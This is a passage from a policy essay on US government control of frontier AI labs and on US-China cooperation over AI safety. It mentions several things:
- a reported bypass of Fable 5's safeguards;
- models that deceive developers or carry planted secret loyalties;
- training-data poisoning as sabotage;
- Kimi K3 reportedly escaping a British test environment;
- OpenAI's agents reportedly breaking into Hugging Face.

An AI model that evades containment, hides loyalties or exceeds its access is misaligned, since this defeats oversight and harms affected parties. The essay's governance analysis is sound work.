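But a lab that can't access its model on a classified network can't protect it there either. Each classified network that holds a copy of the weights is another place spies could steal them from. Government networks may be better defended than the labs' own, and nobody has shown that these copies are less secure. Still, the lab would be relying on people it doesn't employ to protect its most valuable file, and it might never learn of a theft.

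NSPM-11 bans unauthorized surveillance and censorship, but it makes agency heads responsible for their own agencies' compliance and names no outside body to check them. It leaves the most sensitive questions to a classified annex. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from EPIC, which once asked about Google and the NSA, dismisses the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as lip service. Of the four government actions, the memorandum is the only one that offers labs serious help against spies, and it also strengthens the government's control over whatever it buys from them.

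### A voluntary test run by the NSA

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about testing models rather than guarding them. Trump signed it on 2 June. The process has three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA director uses it to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".
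3. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public may wait a good deal longer.

The order opens with a promise to protect American intellectual property from theft, but its instructions do little to prevent it. Most concern defending government computers and fixing software flaws. The clearest protection is for models that a lab has shared with the government, which officials must keep confidential and guard against their own insiders.

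What the tests measure matters too, because a test of hacking skill could miss a model that deceives its developers but is bad at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, towards AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

Participation is formally voluntary. The order says it doesn't authorize compulsory licensing, and an analysis in Just Security notes that the president would have needed a law authorizing such licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that a licensing system had emerged anyway. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI confirmed the same day that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first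 release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. OpenAI added that this shouldn't become the long-term default.

A company with a finished model loses money every day it waits, so it has reason to agree to whatever speeds up approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials could use this to extract concessions, first useful ones, then demands about what a model may say. The institute gives no example of this happening under the order, but outsiders would struggle to find one. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and then declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

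*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear in October, including which models the framework covers and whether a lab that joins can still share models with other governments. If labs can't, Britain's testers might lose early access to American models, which would be bad for safety. The order gives the state more control over who gets a model and when, but does almost nothing to protect a lab's secrets.

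### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls on its two best models. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

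Anthropic wrote that the letter didn't explain the danger. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them too.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with added filters, so the government had reason to worry that someone would get past them all and gain the full model's hacking abilities. But thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US and British governments, hadn't produced a complete bypass, and a narrow one is weak grounds for recalling a product from hundreds of millions of people.

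The legal basis was also shaky. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained fit for a model that people use over the internet. An earlier regulation would have created a control category for model weights, but the administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users, citing "significant progress" on the risks in a letter described by Fortune (2026). Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

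Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests the administration acted less from fear of the model than from a desire to hurt a company it was already fighting. The company's quarrel with the Pentagon makes that plausible. But OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order, so at least some officials probably feared what the new models could do.

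The order did nothing to stop anyone from stealing weights or research. It may have accidentally interrupted distillation, because with Fable 5 switched off for everyone, Moonshot would have had only three days in June to collect the answers it allegedly used to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access to the models, which probably hindered its safety or security work. The lasting effect is greater government control, because Anthropic now has to cooperate with the government over models it hasn't built yet.

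Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block dangerous releases, but under a law that requires a fair, transparent process and technical evidence. This would also be better for officials, because an order based on a doubtful reading of export rules might not survive in court, and they could need the power for a more dangerous model.

### One project or several?

If agencies guard the labs, vet their staff and decide when models may be released, the government might eventually prefer to merge the labs. Aschenbrenner expects something like this by about 2028. In his version, several hundred leading researchers from different labs move to a secure site, and the companies work with the state much as aircraft makers do. He is more afraid of a company chief controlling superintelligence than of a president doing so, because a president faces courts, Congress and elections.

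A single project has some advantages. It would leave fewer buildings to guard, let inspectors go to one place, and end the race between American labs.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought weighed these points in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively opposed merging the projects. They found the effect on security unclear, because a single project might have better defences but would also attract stronger attacks. A merger might also alarm China into racing harder. They worried most about the concentration of power, since a single project would have no domestic competitor to restrain it.

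Suppose three labs each face an independent 30% chance of theft. The chance that spies steal from at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A merged project that still faced a 30% risk would be far safer. But if spies tried so much harder to rob the merged project that its risk rose above 66%, the merger would have made theft more likely. The agencies could instead help the three labs without merging them. If that halved each lab's risk to 15%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 39%, and nobody would have a monopoly.

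*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), also from Forethought, explains why a monopoly would be dangerous even in an established democracy. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and some may refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model before others adopt it. Or a small group could keep abilities such as hacking and military planning to itself.

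Under lock-down, two-person rules and signed software would make it harder for a lone employee to plant a secret loyalty, but strict secrecy would make exclusive access easier to hide, especially if the few officials who know about a model are also the ones who would use it. In his reply about courts and Congress, Aschenbrenner assumes that both know what to look for. A court did find illegal retaliation in the Anthropic case, but only after six months, and the president had announced the events on social media.

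On balance, the argument for merging the labs is weak. Agencies can share warnings with three companies almost as easily as with one, and a law that makes every American lab slow down at the same point would address the race among them. The remaining advantage is that one project is simpler to inspect, but this matters only if the inspectors are independent of the people running it.

### Safeguards for a partnership

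Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. They also want independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company or official controls all of it. NSPM-11 already calls for agencies to use several suppliers, though mainly to avoid dependence on one company. It also requires AI systems to operate within the law, so a model that refuses to help break the law ought to be acceptable.

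Checks for hidden loyalties would have to cover changes that agencies make themselves. NSPM-11 lets them customize commercial models, and an agency could add a loyalty that the original developer never sees. Someone outside that agency should therefore test the customized model before it goes into service.

The government should also separate the jobs of protector, customer and judge. The NSA director currently decides which models count as covered, while the agency helps secure labs and uses AI for its own spying. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic, bought its models and then declared it a risk. A civilian agency could take over the licensing-type decisions and pass on the NSA's warnings. The warnings would lose some detail, and labs would sometimes wait longer for urgent ones, but they could refuse the NSA as a customer without worrying about their defences.

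### Four signs of absorption

Outsiders cannot see everything an agency does in a partnership with a lab, but they can more easily observe whether the lab can refuse a request, whether it can publish, who reviews the agency, and whether the arrangement expires.

| Government action | Can the company refuse? | Can it publish? | Who reviews the government? | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting by the Pentagon | It did, and suffered for it | Yes, but a court found that the government punished it for doing so | Two courts, which disagreed | No, the president meant his ban to be permanent |
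| Partnerships under NSPM-11 | Yes, they are for "willing" companies | The memorandum doesn't say | Nobody outside the executive branch is named | No |
| Testing under Order 14409 | On paper | Unclear, because the framework is secret | Nobody outside the executive branch is named | No |
| Export order of 12 June | No | Yes, Anthropic objected in public the same day | Courts, if a company sues | No, and Commerce can bring it back |

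A lab's ability to refuse an agency's request means little if the agency can retaliate elsewhere. USA Today reported in 2006 that the telephone company Qwest had turned down an NSA request for customers' call records because the agency had no court order. Qwest's former chief executive later claimed that the NSA had withheld contracts as punishment, though he never proved it. A lab and an agency could agree in their contract that refusing one request won't affect security help or other contracts. Without such a clause, a lab should assume that the agency will retaliate if it refuses.

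AI labs could publish roughly how often intelligence agencies ask to see, change or delay a model, while keeping the details of each request secret. After the Snowden disclosures, several internet companies sued for permission to say how many national security requests they received, and in 2014 the government let them publish the numbers in broad ranges. If a lab's numbers rose from a few a year to hundreds, the public would know that its relationship with the agencies had changed.

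Outside review is the hardest to get. From 1945 to 1975 the main American telegraph companies gave the army, and later the NSA, copies of international telegrams. The companies were uneasy, and in 1947 the defence secretary assured them that the administration wouldn't prosecute. No court had approved the programme, and it ended only when the Senate began to investigate the intelligence agencies. For three decades nobody independent asked whether the companies should still be taking part, though their executives may have thought of themselves as patriotic volunteers.

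Judges can review such arrangements now, but they are reluctant to overrule officials on security. When the Washington appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's blacklisting in April, it weighed the harm to one company against the danger of interfering with the military during a war. This reluctance makes independent reviewers with technical staff more important.

An expiry date helps only if the people who vote on renewal know what they are renewing. Congress gave an end date to the law behind the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records, then renewed it several times while the public did not know how the agency was using it. In 2015, two years after Snowden revealed the programme, Congress let the law lapse and replaced it with a narrower one. An agreement between an AI lab and an intelligence agency could end after two years unless both sides renewed it, and it could require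 the agency to publish a summary of what it had asked for and what help it had given before any renewal.

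## Can states that spy on each other still cooperate on AI safety?

If intelligence agencies guard an American AI lab and vet its staff, foreign governments will probably treat the lab as part of the American state. China might then prepare for whatever it imagines is happening inside, and an agreement to slow down together would be harder to reach. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties for decades while stealing each other's secrets, so spying doesn't rule out cooperation.

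### How a locked lab looks from Beijing

In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attackers have the advantage and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

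Protecting model weights from spies is defensive and does not in itself threaten China. But a country secretly rushing to build superintelligence would also want a fortified data centre with no outside connections and security-cleared staff who may not discuss their work. Chinese satellites can photograph the building but not the model inside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. Each may then fear that the other is about to gain a large lead.

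A lockdown would also reduce contact between scientists. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers, though most of these papers have no foreign co-author. Rules for lab staff wouldn't directly affect university researchers. But lab staff know the newest models best, and strict travel rules would keep them away from meetings with their Chinese counterparts.

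China also limits travel, including through the restrictions at DeepSeek. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets there. Some of the contact would therefore disappear even if American labs stayed as open as they are now.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, thinks the story that supporters tell about China causes much of the harm. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that the evidence doesn't support the idea that the US and China are racing for a decisive advantage through superintelligence, but that believing in such a race could start one. He makes a shorter version of the argument in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay for The Wire China. He thinks American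 companies are pursuing superintelligence, while China's strategy focuses on long-term development.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose author works with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race in newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, used the idea in an essay against AI safety regulation. The companies' interest in the story doesn't make it false, but Rendall and his co-authors, writing in October 2026, also find that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

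China could change course quickly, and its labs are close enough behind for that to matter. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is a good reason to be careful about how a lock-down is justified. Labs can adopt most of the same security measures to guard against criminals, disloyal employees and their own models, without presenting them as part of a contest for world dominance.

### The Manhattan Trap

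*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous, even if the people who want to race are right in their assumptions. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

A rival that expects total defeat has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the country that built it if the builders lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government.

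A state can race without much risk of attack only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or expect to win themselves. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project of the necessary size. A failed attempt to hide it might be worse than openness, because a rival that discovered the project would assume the secrecy had a purpose.

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. People often describe arms races instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does.

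Let *p* be the probability one government assigns to the other holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these numbers, cooperation could make sense even if inspections were very unreliable.

But the numbers are only an illustration, and they make being left behind just one point worse than a race between both. Many officials would consider it far worse. The advantage of racing alone could also be larger, particularly if the cheat can steal the other side's best model and start from there. The same calculation gives very different results when these values change:

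| Value of racing alone | Value of being left behind | Trust needed before holding back is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 6 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |
| 6 | −20 | 84% |

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the resulting trap the "suicide region". Both governments know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. That government will go ahead. To change its mind, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

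So their case for cooperation is weaker than it appears from the 11%. It still shows that a government can want to cooperate for purely selfish reasons, and that such a government most needs evidence about what the other side is doing. A lock-down makes that evidence harder to get, but it also makes cheating by theft less rewarding.

### Treaties between spies

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold codes to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985. During that time, in 1972, the US and Soviet governments agreed to limit their long-range missiles and missile defences, and set rules to stop their warships from harassing each other. Aldrich Ames was selling CIA secrets to Moscow in 1987, when the two governments signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

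Some spying even helped the two sides cooperate. The 1972 agreements had no inspectors, so each side checked the other's missiles by satellite. Both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide missiles from them. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the treaty on missile defences, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation.

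However, the satellites let each side count the other's weapons, not copy them. The thefts by Walker and Ames did nothing for arms control, and the treaties survived them because both governments expected spying and wanted the treaties anyway. AI may be a harder case, because someone who steals a model's weights has the model, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build any missile whose plans it stole.

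Governments have also shared safety technology with enemies. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited if neither had an accident. Bucknall and his co-authors note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this and later American attempts in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that the complexity of the technology matters. One government can pass on a simple idea from a distance, but a complicated system requires specialists from both countries to work side by side and share know-how, which takes trust and could expose secrets.

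American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together in the 1990s on keeping nuclear material safe from theft. The programme collapsed in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. That year the US government also jailed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, on 59 charges of mishandling secret data. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before prosecutors dropped all but one charge and the judge apologized to him.

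This episode supports the critics of a lock-down more strongly than anything in the Soviet case. The two countries were working together to guard nuclear material, which both wanted, until an accusation of unrelated spying ended the work. But the programme was small, and few politicians would have defended it. The US-Soviet missile treaties mattered much more to both governments, and they survived actual espionage.

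### A stolen model keeps its value in a pause

Some supporters of strong security argue that it would make an agreement possible. Suppose the United States and China agreed to pause development for a year just before building an automated AI researcher. A stolen model soon goes out of date in a race, but during a pause it would remain one of the best in the world. Either the other signatory or a third country outside the agreement could steal the model and secretly train its successor while the victim kept its promise.

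A data limit strict enough for a race may therefore be too loose for a pause. If Chinese labs are four to nine months behind, a 1-terabyte file that takes a year to copy is well protected. But in a two-year pause, the most Amodei hopes to gain, copying should take more than two years. That requires a limit of about 125 kilobits per second, or lower if a smaller version of the model would be worth stealing.

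Chinese labs would need much the same protection, and Washington would have good reason to want that. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear material so that nobody else could get it. A lab could also undo the pause by publishing its weights, as several Chinese labs do now.

This argument is sound but incomplete, because lab security can't stop a government from training its own model in a hidden data centre. A pause would need inspections to detect that. Negotiators also shouldn't wait until every lab is secure, because the SL5 protections are years away and a pause might be most useful before then.

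### Should rivals be able to see in?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that peace may depend on rivals being able to watch and disrupt each other's AI projects. This is the most direct challenge to a full lock-down, and it comes from three people who take the Chinese threat seriously. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published the paper.

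They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No superpower will let another gain a monopoly on superintelligence, or risk losing control of it, if it can prevent this. A state that tries must expect others to sabotage the project. Knowing this, it will hold back. The plan includes a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

1. Spies read the lab's messages and watch its staff and buildings.
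2. Hackers or insiders steal the weights, or secretly spoil the training.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the data centre or its power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy them.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower steps work only if labs are vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a fortified AI project to a missile shield, which could have tempted a country to strike first because it no longer feared retaliation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences for that reason, and they want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify giant data centres. They also doubt that fortification would work, since building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

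They do want labs to be secure against well-funded terrorists and employees who would publish the weights on principle, a standard close to RAND's SL3. But they call security against a superpower "implausible". They think moving staff to a remote site and removing everyone who can't get a clearance would drive away talent, fail to keep China out and make an attack more likely.

Some of MAIM's critics accept this part of the reasoning. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would be left to deter them, a situation they call dangerously unstable. A perfect lock-down would thus leave states with only violent ways to stop a reckless project.

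Leaks may also make rivals less afraid of whoever is ahead. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge spreads so fast that racing ahead often helps competitors instead of leaving them behind. If China expects to match each OpenAI advance within nine months, it has less reason to panic about OpenAI's progress. If a lockdown stopped the leaks, rivals might think the leader was close to a permanent advantage.

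This is a strong objection to a secret race under perfect security, but it isn't a good reason to leave the weights easy to steal, because theft is the wrong way to deter a rival. Copying a dangerous model doesn't stop the project that made it, and it leaves two states with the model instead of one. A security flaw that lets in China's spies may also let in North Korea's.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that attackers could sabotage an AI model by poisoning its training data or corrupting its weights. The model might fail, but it might also stay capable and end up with damaged safeguards or goals that nobody intended. The developer may not find out, since training often goes wrong for reasons unrelated to sabotage.

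Deterrence depends mainly on rivals knowing that a dangerous project exists and roughly how far along it is, which doesn't require a copy of it. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that inspections will replace some of the spying. A government that makes its labs much harder to spy on should therefore offer inspections at the same time, so that its rival doesn't have to guess what the labs are doing.

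### What an inspector would have to learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that arms treaties are rare because inspections reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman use this work. An inspector has to see enough to catch cheating, but if the inspector also sees how to defeat the country's defences, the country will prefer an arms race.

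Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each monitored one of the other's missile plants without the right to enter the production halls. American inspectors lived next to a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile as they came out of the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

An AI lab would be harder to check from the gate. Inspectors could confirm that it kept to a limit on total computing power by counting the chips going in and measuring the electricity. But a data centre can draw about as much power when it answers customers' questions as when it trains a new model. To check a ban on automated AI research, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing.

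Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the ordinary economy. Satellites would find the buildings, and auditors, whistleblowers and records kept by the chips could provide the remaining evidence. They concede that better methods could reduce the scale of training and make control harder, which seems to be happening already, judging by Anthropic's recent training figures.

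One possible solution is to have an AI system inspect the lab. It would read the lab's code and commands on site and report only whether the lab had kept the agreement. A human inspector could remember a valuable training method and take it home, but both sides could erase the AI inspector afterwards. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe this as speculative. The lab would have to trust that the inspector wasn't a spy, and the other country would have to trust that the lab hadn't tampered with it.

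Bucknall and his co-authors suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them, which would make it hard for either country to hide a back door. This is one of the few problems on which American and Chinese scientists could work together without discussing anything secret, and it would be much better to finish the work before a crisis.

Even a good inspector would struggle to inspect a lab built to the SL5 draft, because the draft restricts every device and person that enters the network. The lab's designers could reserve a place for sealed monitoring equipment now. If they don't, then once the lab is built they may have to choose between its security and an agreement with China.

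### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and his co-authors assessed the risk that joint work in four areas of safety research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage. They considered the first two areas below easier for rivals to work on together than the last two.

| Area | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
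| Ways to verify claims | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about hardware, or a partner may add a back door |
| Common rules and definitions | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments may push rules that favour their own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Computers or software for safety experiments | A partner may misuse it or tamper with it |
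| Tests of dangerous abilities | Checking whether a model helps people make weapons | The tests may reveal national-security secrets |

These are researchers' judgments rather than measurements, and the examples within each area differ a lot in how much they reveal. For instance, a general program for running tests reveals far less than the questions about weapons put into it.

The list of common rules includes standards for protecting weights. Labs in both countries could agree on how to encrypt a model or how to let outsiders check a lab's security, while each kept its own alarms and weaknesses secret. Some of the SL5 ideas resemble the nuclear locks of the 1960s. A hard limit on outgoing data, for example, is simple, and any Chinese lab can copy it because the draft is public. Secure chips are more like the complicated systems in Ding's study, and American export controls would stop most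 joint work on them anyway.

Intelligence agencies may dislike even this much. If Chinese labs adopted good security, the NSA would see less of what they were building. The United States would then need inspections for the same reason China does.

### What happened in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the United States and China were on bad terms over AI but diplomatically active. In September, the American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. China called the accusations groundless, and a headline that month reported that it was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models (Martindale (2026), *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Yet after a summit the same month, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for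 reporting AI incidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no written statement that included this. That month, a new US rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

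Accusations of theft didn't stop the two governments from talking. Earlier, in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, even though American officials were still dealing with Chinese hackers who had broken into the country's largest telephone companies.

But neither government gave up much in these agreements, and nobody can check most of them. In a June 2026 Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of a US-China agreement on AI arms control, and a dialogue without details doesn't change that. We also can't tell from these events how China would react to a full lockdown, because the American labs are still at or just below SL3.

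China's government seems to worry about some of the same dangers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this concern through official documents. In September 2024, China's internet regulator said in a safety framework that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. A year later, it revised the framework to add that AI might suddenly leap in intelligence. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, has published an article on loss of control.

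Chinese regulators have also set practical rules, telling developers of AI agents in May 2026 to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Anthropic has suggested putting independent monitors inside American AI companies, but China hasn't proposed this for its own. Rules also don't show how careful the labs are in practice. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

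The same officials also see American AI as a threat. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The state-run Global Times dismissed Anthropic's call to slow down AI as a Cold War tactic. Anthropic also supports chip controls against China, so a Chinese official could easily suspect that a pause is meant to keep China behind, even though some Americans want one for safety reasons.

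Public accusations and chip controls probably damage trust more than securing American model weights does. Chip controls deprive Chinese companies of hardware they could otherwise buy, while securing weights only prevents theft. The parts of a lockdown most likely to hurt cooperation are secrecy about what a lab is building and rules that keep its scientists from meeting foreigners.

The incident channel could be the most useful result of 2026, because both governments would want to hear quickly about an AI agent that had escaped. Under a similar arrangement, the naval agreement of 1972, American and Soviet officers met every year to discuss dangerous encounters, even when relations were poor. Practical help can also cross the border. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company investigated the attack with an open model from China's Z.AI because the more restricted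 American models had been less useful. Two months later, the agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Z.AI.
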